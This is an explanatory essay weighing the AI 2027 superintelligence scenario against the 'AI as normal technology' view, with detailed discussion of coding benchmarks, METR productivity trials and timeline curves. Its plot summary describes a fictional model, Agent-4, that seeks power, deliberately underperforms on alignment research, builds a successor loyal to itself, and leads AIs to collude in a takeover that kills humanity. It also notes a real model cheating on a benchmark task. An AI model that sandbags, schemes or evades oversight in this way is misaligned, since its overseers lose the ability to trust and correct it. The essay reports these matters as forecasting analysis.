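# AI 2027 and its normal-technology critics: the objections and the forecasters' replies

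## What does AI 2027 predict, and who disputes it?

*AI 2027* is a detailed story about how artificial intelligence might develop between mid-2025 and 2030. The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit research group in Berkeley, California, released it on 3 April 2025. In the story, AI takes over the work of AI research during 2027, improves much faster than human researchers could improve it, and surpasses people at every cognitive task by the end of that year. The story has two endings, one in which AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and another in which people stay in charge.

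The best-known opposing account, *AI as Normal Technology*, came out the same month as AI 2027. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote it for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, and that people and institutions will decide how to use it along the way. Both camps think AI matters a great deal, but they disagree about the pace of change and who will end up in control.

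Five people wrote *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had written a fairly successful AI scenario in 2021, led the work and set its overall vision. Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative, wrote the first draft in early 2024 and later concentrated on the supporting forecasts. Thomas Larsen, founder of the Center for AI Policy, joined in summer 2024, and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, handled computing power and security. Scott Alexander, who introduced the scenario on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, volunteered part-time and rewrote the drafts to make them readable.

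### The storyline

AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real company leads the field. In late 2025 OpenBrain decides to focus on AI that helps with AI research, because automating more of its own research will help it outpace its American and Chinese rivals. Its 2026 model, Agent-1, is a fast but scatterbrained coding assistant. Agent-2, in January 2027, lets every researcher at the company manage a team of AIs. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 private, but in February Chinese spies steal its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. OpenBrain now has a competitor close behind it, which gives it a reason not to slow down for the rest of the story.

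In March 2027 the Agent-2 copies help produce two technical advances. The first lets a model reason by feeding long lists of numbers back into itself, where earlier models had to write their reasoning out as text. The numbers carry far more information than text, but people can't read them. The second is a training loop. The company uses a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model than it would normally give, by allowing more thinking time and running many copies in parallel. It then trains a new model to produce those answers with less computing power, and repeats the process with the new model.

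The result is Agent-3, which can do any coding job in AI research. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which AI 2027 estimates are equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. Agent-3 still lacks "research taste", the judgement about what to study and which experiments to run. Because programming labour is now plentiful, OpenBrain builds many training exercises to correct that weakness, which is how the scenario moves from automated coding to automated research.

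AI 2027 marks the progression with four milestones: superhuman coder, superhuman AI researcher, superintelligent AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. Kokotajlo drew them on an office whiteboard for a visiting journalist as SC > SAR > SIAR > ASI, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025).

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the race ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | Does the best human coder's job on AI research tasks, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 |
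| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same, for all cognitive tasks in AI research | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | Vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

The first three definitions concern only AI research. The fourth requires superiority in every field, including law, politics and engineering, and AI 2027 allows one month to get there from the third. Each stage shortens the next because it produces better AIs to do the research.

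A second strand of the plot concerns alignment, which means training an AI so that its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is better at AI research than any human. Its training rewarded success at difficult tasks, but could check honesty only in a narrow range of cases. As a result, Agent-4 develops drives to succeed, grow and gain influence, and treats the company's rules as a hindrance. Its overseers catch it when they add random noise to copies of Agent-4 and the copies get better at some alignment research, which suggests that the undisturbed model had been holding back. A whistleblower leaks the findings to the *New York Times*, and a joint committee of company executives and government officials votes on whether to keep using the system, at which point the story splits.

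In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests rather than the company's. By December 2027 senior officials rely on Agent-5 for advice, and the narrator says this was probably the last month in which people could have kept control. The public gets access only in 2028. The United States and China then set up special zones that waive regulation and let AI direct factory construction. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million robots a month, and the zone economy on its own would double in about a year, compared with about twenty years for today's world economy. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs negotiate a peace under which a jointly designed successor replaces them both, but the successor in fact serves the two AIs' goals. In mid-2030 it kills nearly all the remaining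 humans with biological weapons because they are in the way of its expansion.

The AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown ending after the race ending, from the same starting point. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain keeps Agent-4 running at first, but cuts off the shared memory its copies use to coordinate. Researchers then question the copies separately until their accounts contradict one another, and shut the system down. OpenBrain goes back to a weaker design, Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English, and uses what it learns from reading that reasoning to train an aligned successor. Meanwhile, the President gives OpenBrain most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to protect its lead. By February 2028, the third model in this safer line outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. Broadly superhuman AI therefore arrives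 only a couple of months later than in the race ending. This ending also leads to a deal with China, in which only the American AI is aligned.

### What kind of forecast this is

In a note added in November 2025, the AI 2027 authors explain that when they published, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were somewhat later. The two are consistent because a forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other individual year and still put more than half of the total probability on later years. The authors were correcting the impression, easily taken from the title, that the scenario claims superintelligence will arrive in 2027.

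The authors describe the pace of progress within 2027 as roughly their median guess. In that year, AI goes from a capable AI engineer to a system that beats all humans at everything, though they allow that this could happen about five times faster or slower. The start date is a different kind of estimate, so the objection that it is too early is separate from the objection that the later progress is too fast.

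Some of the gap between the story and the medians comes from how the authors worked. In AXRP's *50* (2026), the fiftieth episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland recalled that the timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. By publication the median had moved later, but moving the whole plot back a year or two would have taken a great deal of rewriting. The forecasts of computing power were made early and used directly in the story. The supplements on timing and on the speed of the later stages came late and mostly explain the authors' reasoning, although they did inform the spacing of the milestones. An error in one of those supplements weakens the case for the dates without showing that the sequence of events is wrong. The story's vividness is also not evidence that the numbers behind it are right.

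The scenario's detail also counts against it, because every specific event added to a story makes the whole story less likely. Lifland gives perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop, which the authors picked because they wanted to commit to something concrete. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in 2026 that the scenario was their best guess, at each point, of what was most likely to happen next. Lifland is more wary of that method, because a writer who always chooses the most likely next event ends up with a world that is too calm. In his example, a dramatic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month never makes it into the story, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. He thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, though he accepts that critics would have seized on each one.

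The authors wrote the race ending first, as the one that seemed most plausible to them, and then wrote the slowdown ending to show what success might look like from there. Lifland says they tried for some time to write a slowdown that would still work if alignment took longer than two or three months, but could not find a version whose geopolitics seemed realistic. They do not recommend either path. They held about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from over 100 people, which is more than most fiction involves, but the result is still a scenario and not a measurement. It seems fair to hold them to the parts they most wanted to get right: the order of the milestones, the approximate timing, the misalignment and the involvement of governments.

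### What "normal technology" means

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute sets out a worldview rather than a rival storyline. They mean "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat the technology. They present this view as their median outcome, without attaching probabilities, and describe it in broad terms, whereas *AI 2027* describes one likely path in detail.

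Their framework divides technological change into four stages:

- Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models, that make AI more capable.
- Innovation is product development: turning those methods into applications that consumers and businesses can use.
- Adoption is the decision of a person, team or firm to use one of those applications.
- Diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. For a sufficiently disruptive technology, firms may have to reorganise, and norms and laws may have to change.

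Each stage runs at its own speed, and rapid progress in one need not speed up the next. A laboratory can release a better model in an afternoon to anyone with an internet connection, but people need time to change how they work and to learn where the model fails, and organisations need longer. With earlier general-purpose technologies, those that affect most of the economy, the feedback between building applications and spreading their use took decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor see no reason to expect AI to be different.

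Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI's benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy it, and much less when a laboratory develops it. On this view, the speed of progress in methods has no direct bearing on the speed of impact, and they say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The two accounts are hardest to reconcile here, because in *AI 2027* nearly everything decisive happens inside one company before the public has access to the systems, and Agent-4 never goes on sale. OpenBrain's own use of its models seems to count as deployment too, but it faces the fewest of the obstacles on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely, since the users are experts, regulation is light and there are no customers to persuade.

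Narayanan and Kapoor's "normal" technologies include ones as important as electricity and the internet. They accept that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, and they describe a future with far more advanced AI than today's. In that future, a growing share of human work consists of specifying what AI should do and supervising it. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay by both camps, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues report Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI could in the long run automate most cognitive tasks, much as machines took over most physical ones. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as a separate species that determines its own future, and the idea that controlling it requires drastic policy or a scientific breakthrough.

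"AI as Normal Technology" leaves out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. This is a reasonable limit for an essay, but the military is one of the three groups whose use of AI drives the plot of *AI 2027*, along with the AI companies and the government.

### How the exchange has gone

- April 2025: both works appear, and both reach a much wider readership than their authors expected.
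- May and June 2025: members of the two camps hold three public debates. Kokotajlo debates Kapoor, and separately Narayanan, on the podcast Bankless. Lifland debates Kapoor.
- July 2025: Larsen, Kapoor and the computer-security researcher Nicholas Carlini attend a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The participants look for strongly held disagreements about the near term and, to their surprise, fail to find any.
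- Summer 2025: Alexander answers the normal-technology essay for the forecasters in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He disputes six of its theses: that advanced AI will spread slowly, that strict speed limits apply to AI progress, that superintelligence is meaningless or impossible, that control suffices without alignment, that "speculative" risks deserve low priority, and that there is no need to prepare for risks that are not yet pressing.
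- September 2025: Narayanan and Kapoor publish a guide to their essay, which clears up common misreadings of the word "normal".
- November 2025: the joint essay, which Carlini drafted, lists eleven points of agreement.
- 2026: the forecasters turn to policy. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on their new proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Rodriguez and Cox interviewed Kokotajlo about it, and Lifland went back over the original scenario on AXRP in August.

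Alexander replies that the main disagreement is one of paradigm. The forecasters expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the research that produces better AI, to begin within two to ten years of his writing. If that happens, they think the resulting systems will make most estimates of AI's limits irrelevant. Much of the normal-technology essay is about hospitals, courts and factories, and in their view it describes a period that may be brief.

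The joint essay narrows the dispute by defining "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works autonomously at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything they do, faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will broadly be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that the result will not be normal if anyone develops and deploys it within the decade. They disagree about how it could come about. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a company can build it in a laboratory, for example by scaling up language models, and think it would take a long feedback loop with the real world. The forecasters see present systems as early forms of it. Each side can therefore say what would show that its own framework had failed.

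### The other critics, and what they attack

Several other people object to *AI 2027* without sharing the normal-technology view. The pseudonymous physicist titotal checked the mathematics of the timing forecast in June 2025 and found its curves poorly supported, an objection that doesn't rely on any theory of how technologies spread. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the start-up Mechanize, also expects AI to take longer than *AI 2027* predicts, but unlike Narayanan and Kapoor he thinks it will eventually automate most work and cause explosive economic growth. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that large language models can lead to general intelligence, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on the limits of any one technique. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, accepts much of the fast progress the forecasters describe for the sake of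 argument, but disputes the ending because he expects the same progress to strengthen humanity's defences.

Between them, the critics go after four links in the scenario's chain:

1. From test results to a superhuman coder. The forecasters reach early 2027 partly by extending a trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such tests capture professional work, and titotal doubts the way the forecasters extended the trend.
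2. From a superhuman coder to research that accelerates itself. Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to enter AI research gradually, as it has already begun to do. Erdil expects a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold the loop back.
3. From automated AI research to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than people working with AI, and they think that much of the knowledge it would need comes only from slow contact with the world.
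4. From superintelligence to a transformed economy and an AI takeover. Here Narayanan and Kapoor point to the time that firms and institutions need to adapt, and to the many ordinary ways of stopping a capable system from acquiring power. Buterin's objection about defences belongs here too.

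## Does coding skill on benchmarks carry over to real work?

The scenario's first step is an AI that can do all the programming at a leading AI company. No such system existed in spring 2025, so the forecasters had to use tests on much smaller jobs to estimate when one would arrive. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used two methods in *Timelines Forecast*. The first extends the trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete at a stated success rate. The second, called benchmarks-and-gaps, starts with a test they expect AI to master soon and adds time for everything the test leaves out. Lifland gives the second method significantly more weight because he thinks it is useful to estimate the gaps explicitly.

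### From a test score to a superhuman coder

The target is a superhuman coder. A company has one when it can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. These tasks include implementing experiments but not deciding which experiments to run.

Lifland and Jurkovic start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering problems from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. A typical problem is to write a script that trains a model, or to make existing code run faster. Each problem has a scoring function, so a person or an AI can try something, look at the score and try again. In METR's tests, people reached a median score of 0.12 in two hours and 0.66 in eight. The best AI in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored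 about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best one. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven problems, dropping one because a model could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it.

They set saturation, the point at which the test has little left to measure, at a score of 1.5. That is better than about 95% of human attempts and roughly what they thought the best human would average. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores, assuming a ceiling of around 2.0, and it reached 1.5 in 2026. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while Jurkovic's ended in November 2026. They thought agents with this score could sometimes work for hours with little help but would still need substantial supervision on real eight-hour tasks. Neither forecaster expected such agents to be superhuman coders.

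To get from there to the superhuman coder, they defined a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before, and estimated the time between them. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied a third set of estimates by pooling two professional forecasters. The medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate, were:

| Gap | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
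|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month, with clear instructions and automatic tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling 500,000 lines of code or more | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | A vague description of the goal and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that have to work together | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of a leading AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
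| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Obstacles nobody has thought of | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The sums somewhat understate the median of the total, because most of the estimates have long upper tails. But the calendar time is shorter than the total, because the model assumes that AI speeds up AI research along the way. At saturation, progress in algorithms runs 5% to 60% faster than in 2024. Lifland's median estimate is that it runs 8.5 times faster by the time the superhuman coder arrives, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. The date of the first milestone therefore already depends on some of the acceleration that the milestone is supposed to cause.

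An error in the code exaggerated that help. In an example from Lifland and Jurkovic, research should run 1.87 times faster halfway to the superhuman coder, but the program produced 3.06. They disclosed the mistake in December 2025 and estimated that it had shifted the model's median by about nine months. The original April 2025 version of the method gave medians of December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. A month later, Lifland moved his to March 2030, mainly because he had modelled the diminishing returns to research effort more carefully.

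The individual estimates are also rough. Lifland's six months for feedback loops came from a series of guesses. He thought that taking away repeated scoring would set an AI back 1 to 18 months, scaled that up because real work is much harder to evaluate, then scaled it down because an AI that can manage huge projects will already have closed most of the gap. He had OpenAI's o3-mini combine the ranges and kept its answer, 0.8 to 45 months, because it seemed roughly right. Jurkovic had a little more data. On METR's tasks, AI performance on the messier ones lagged performance on the cleaner ones by about 15 months for tasks of under an hour and about 7 months for longer tasks.

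FutureSearch's forecasters put the same gap at 18 months, partly because AI agents on RE-Bench had called the scoring function 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. Much of the agents' performance came from adjusting the initial settings and checking whether their score went up, but most jobs don't provide such a score.

### What the tests leave out

Narayanan and Kapoor object that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they do not measure the ability people take them to measure. In the joint essay, Lifland and colleagues illustrate the point with SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects that an AI solves by writing a code change that passes automatic tests. Narayanan and Kapoor think an AI could solve these problems better than any human and still be unable to start replacing software engineers. They expect people to outperform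 the best AIs in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

The two camps largely agree about reliability, which is a separate difficulty. A benchmark score is an average, so a system with a high score can still make mistakes that no competent person would. The joint essay gives the example of booking a flight to Paris. A human travel agent might choose a departure time you dislike, but won't send you to London by accident. None of its writers would be very surprised if AI still could not do this reliably on an ordinary website at the end of 2029. They expect AI to be useful anyway wherever a person can reasonably check the work.

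That condition would be hard to meet with the superhuman coder, because thirty times as many agents working thirty times as fast would produce about 900 times the output of the human engineers, who could check only a tiny fraction of it. Lifland and Jurkovic do require the coder to be reliable, succeeding on 80% of month-long projects. They think equally capable human teams would succeed on less than 50%, and they require more of the AI because its skills are less even than people's.

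The objection is hardest to quantify for work that nobody can specify or mark automatically. A benchmark needs a task description and a scoring rule, so it excludes deciding what the task should be and judging whether the result is good. Lifland concedes much of this. He writes that he and others have repeatedly been surprised by fast progress on easily scored tasks, while seeing less real-world impact than they would have expected. He also says he may be underestimating work that is "hard to even describe" as tasks.

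In the joint essay, the forecasters reply that the gap between benchmark scores and real usefulness is important but smaller than Narayanan and Kapoor think. They count RE-Bench and HCAST, METR's set of timed software tasks, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. This seems reasonable up to a point. RE-Bench problems, unlike exam questions, resemble work that AI engineers do, and the forecasters state how many months they allow for the remaining gap.

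The method's weakness is that a list of gaps includes only those its compilers can think of. Lifland allowed 5.5 months for gaps not on the list, and FutureSearch allowed nearly 15. Without the time-horizon entry, Lifland's estimates for the remaining gaps total about 25 months and FutureSearch's about 62, so people who accept the method can still disagree about the size of the gap by a factor of two and a half.

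### Code that passes its tests

METR (2026) measured one part of this gap directly. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into an open-source project. They came from three of the twelve projects in SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem version of SWE-bench that human reviewers had screened. The maintainers judged whether they would merge, or accept into the project, 296 AI-written changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. METR did not tell them whether a person or an AI had written each change. Because such judgements vary, METR scaled the AI results against the maintainers' acceptance rate for the human-written changes, which was only 68%.

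Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, their acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score. They rejected some changes over style or project conventions, and others because the code broke something else or failed to fix the original problem.

METR does not take this as proof of a basic limit on what AI can do. The models had a single attempt, whereas human contributors normally revise their work after comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. But the jobs were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, and the superhuman coder has to manage projects that change 10,000 or more.

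For the forecast, the size of the gap matters less than whether it is growing. If the share of acceptable code rises as fast as the test scores, the gap only delays the superhuman coder by some number of months, which the forecasters' method can account for, but if it rises more slowly, the delay keeps growing. METR estimated that maintainers' acceptance was improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence, and it is too weak to tell the two cases apart.

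Some of the tests were also faulty. OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. The review found material flaws in 59.4% of the problems. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the problems, was a test that required one particular implementation and so rejected other correct solutions. OpenAI announced these findings in February 2026. It also warned that problems and their solutions had leaked into training data, and recommended that developers switch to a newer test, SWE-bench Pro.

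The best score on SWE-bench Verified had by then risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. The flawed problems OpenAI identified make up about 16% of the set. If models cannot legitimately solve them, the highest practical score is around 84%, and the apparent slowdown was at least partly due to scores approaching that limit. This may also help explain a missed forecast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that forecasters had expected a score of 88% at the end of 2025 and the result was 81%. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page for it, *SWE-bench Verified*.

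According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, leading models went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months on the 731 public problems of SWE-bench Pro, the replacement benchmark. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. An automated screen flagged 286 problems. A review by AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, and a separate group of engineers, five to a problem, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

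These errors both lower and raise scores, because overly strict tests fail correct code and tests that check too little pass incomplete code. If 30% of the problems are broken, a score of 80.3% means the models passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes may be real solutions to badly posed problems, but how many can't be determined from the overall score.

These flaws do not directly establish the construct-validity objection, because a perfectly marked test could still be a poor sample of the job. OpenAI's explanation of the flaws supports the objection more directly. The benchmark's tasks came from discussions between contributors and maintainers, often long ones, and the description, code and tests do not always fit together when separated from those discussions. Taking part in such discussions is also part of a software engineer's job. The flaws do limited damage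 to *AI 2027*, because the forecasters used SWE-bench as only one of several indications of how fast time horizons were growing and based their preferred method on RE-Bench.

### If the benchmarks saturate

In their joint essay, both camps thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028 AI would saturate every capability benchmark in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, the leading models of mid-2025. Those benchmarks include SWE-bench, RE-Bench and question-and-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam. They thought AI could also saturate all three versions of ARC-AGI, a benchmark billed as a test of general intelligence. To meet this standard, a single AI system would have to outscore the best human experts under each benchmark's own rules, without being tuned for each test.

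Coding progress seems to be on the forecast's schedule, and perhaps ahead of it. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were near their practical ceiling by the start of 2026, and scores on SWE-bench Pro rose most of the way to theirs in well under a year. It is harder to tell whether either result meets the essay's definition, which compares the model with an expert working under the same rules, because the over-strict tests would also reject an expert's correct solutions. A score of about 80% could already be expert level, or it could include a lot of memorized or incomplete code.

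The forecasters estimate when a superhuman coder will arrive by counting forward from the date AI saturates RE-Bench. Lifland's original medians put that gap at about three and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace, or less calendar time if AI is speeding up the research. Narayanan and Kapoor think saturation mostly shows that the test is no longer informative, and that AI is still as far as before from doing the untested parts of the job. Both sides predicted saturation, so it shouldn't move anyone much from one view to the other. How quickly AI improves at work that has no scoring function would be better evidence.

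### Developers with and without AI

One way to look for that improvement is to time people at their ordinary work, as METR did between February and June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, most of which they could finish in an hour or two, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). Yet the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified unaided.

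The result of METR's first trial is now out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with later tools, which covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the newcomers, tasks took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

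METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026), a progress report for February 2026, nonetheless says the later models bring "material acceleration". METR based that conclusion as much on its judgement about the missing tasks as on the measured times.

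Self-reported gains are much larger. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times faster with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on how METR asked the question. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR thinks this may be because they remember its earlier findings on how much perceived and actual productivity can differ.

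In a footnote to the AI Futures Project's reply of summer 2025, Alexander mentioned a recent study, without naming METR, in which AI reduced programmers' productivity. He called it "hilarious if true" and argued that it helped the forecasters' case, because if a tool that makes people slower can spread this fast, a tool that works will spread faster. This is a fair point about adoption, which was the subject of that part of his essay, but it doesn't address whether benchmark skill carries over to real work. Fast adoption of a tool that slows its users would suggest that neither test scores nor popularity is a good guide to usefulness.

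The trials are also limited evidence about the superhuman coder, because they measure a person working with AI, while the milestone requires an AI that doesn't need the person. They are useful here mainly because they show change over time. Within about a year, the same kind of measurement went from a slowdown to a probable speed-up, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that benchmark progress came with no progress in real work.

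### Research questions with no scoring function

The most direct test of work that benchmarks don't score comes largely from the critics' side. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central question of a research paper that was not yet public and asked its original authors to grade the results. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely, and that this could have affected the study's design and their interpretation of the results.

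They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and full access to the web. Both papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training or looked them up.

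The agents did all the engineering unaided. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced fully formatted papers. Humans intervened only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, grant a 24-hour extension and ask for clearer writing. The agents' engineering surprised the study's own collaborators, since nine of the eleven who answered had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

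On a scale of 1 to 6, the original authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1, both clear rejections. The agents had begun well, with hypotheses that resembled the human researchers' own early ideas, but they gave up on the ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One agent had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other considered and rejected six approaches within 14 hours, then wrote a paper arguing that no solution of this kind existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called that inference "a huge leap".

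When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the two agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims, and neither started over. Both left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. They also lost track of explicit instructions as the days went by, and both papers ran over the page limit.

Two papers are a small sample, and graders who have already answered a question their own way may be hard on a different approach. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in that company's own software and saw nearly all the same failures, although this agent used up its whole budget in about two days and did find a realistic dataset. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Their earlier pilot runs, with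 the model's extended reasoning switched off, had produced even worse papers, so the result does depend on how capable the system is.

The study is less damaging to *AI 2027* than the grades suggest. The scenario's definition of a superhuman coder excludes choosing and prioritising experiments, where the agents did worst, and includes the kind of engineering they completed. The agents were nowhere near thirty times the speed and number of human engineers, and an agent that forgets its instructions within a week would struggle with a month-long coding project. But most of the failures came from a lack of research taste, which the scenario's AIs acquire between the first milestone in March 2027 and the second in August. The study is mainly evidence against this step being short.

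In the experiment, each system checked its drafts with a reviewing agent, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable automatic judge of research could drive quick progress, because developers could train models against its verdicts. *AI 2027* relies on something similar when OpenBrain builds training exercises for research taste. But another AI reviewing tool recommended accepting some early drafts, and both systems gave its opinion too much weight. Since neither paper deserved acceptance, the experiment could not show whether the stricter reviewer recognises good research or rejects everything.

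## Can the arrival of a superhuman coder be dated from past trends?

The forecasters' other method for dating the superhuman coder extends a trend METR had found, in which AI's time horizon doubled every few months. Lifland and Jurkovic estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need and worked out when the trend would reach it. This method is simpler than benchmarks-and-gaps because it uses one required horizon instead of a list of gaps.

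The AI 2027 forecasters started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. To estimate how quickly that task length doubles, they weighed three figures from METR: 7 months over 2019 to 2025, 3.5 months from 2024 onward (based on few models) and 2.5 months on SWE-bench Verified. They settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

Jurkovic and Lifland disagreed widely about what task length the trend had to reach. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time, and Lifland's was 10 years, with a range from one month to 1,200 years. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the times came from the best humans doing real work. He raised the figure to 10 years because METR's tasks and human testers fall short of that standard.

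The model then adds about 4 months for making the coder cheap and fast enough. It subtracts about 1.2 months because companies' internal models are better than the ones they release, and it shortens the timeline further to account for AI speeding up AI research.

### Two curves

In the exponential version, every doubling takes the same time. If the horizon starts at H and doubles every T months, after t months it is H × 2^(t/T). Superexponential growth is any growth faster than that. In the forecasters' version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so if the first takes T months, the first n take T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 months.

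Suppose an AI has a one-hour horizon and its first doubling takes 4.5 months. It needs 11 doublings to reach about 2,000 hours, which is a working year. These take 49.5 months on the exponential curve and about 31 on the superexponential one, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Because 0.9^n shrinks towards zero as n grows, any number of doublings on the superexponential curve fits within 45 months, and the horizon becomes infinite at month 45.

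The model's actual starting point was 15 minutes. With the median settings, and leaving out the other adjustments, the arithmetic gives these waits:

| Horizon required | Exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 104 months | 41 months |
| Any length at all | No limit | Under 45 months |

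Lifland and Jurkovic's disagreement about the required horizon shifts the forecast date by more than two years if growth is exponential, but by only about eight months if it is superexponential. The choice of curve therefore matters more than what a superhuman coder has to be able to do, at least within the range they considered.

Lifland gave a 45% probability to each of the exponential and superexponential curves, and 10% to a subexponential one, on which each doubling takes 10% longer than the last. Jurkovic gave 50% to the exponential curve, 40% to the superexponential and 10% to the subexponential. Both got a median of 2027 from this method, Lifland's in August.

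### Why would growth speed up?

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the model's code and the reasons given for it. titotal claims no special expertise in AI, and the critique is about modelling, so someone who rejected the normal-technology view would have just as much reason to worry about the superexponential curve.

titotal found four arguments for that curve and thought little of any of them. One was that companies had started releasing models sooner after training them. This actually points the other way, because if older models sat unreleased for longer, the real gaps between models were longer than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove it. Another was the faster doubling since 2024, which could equally be a new exponential or a temporary burst.

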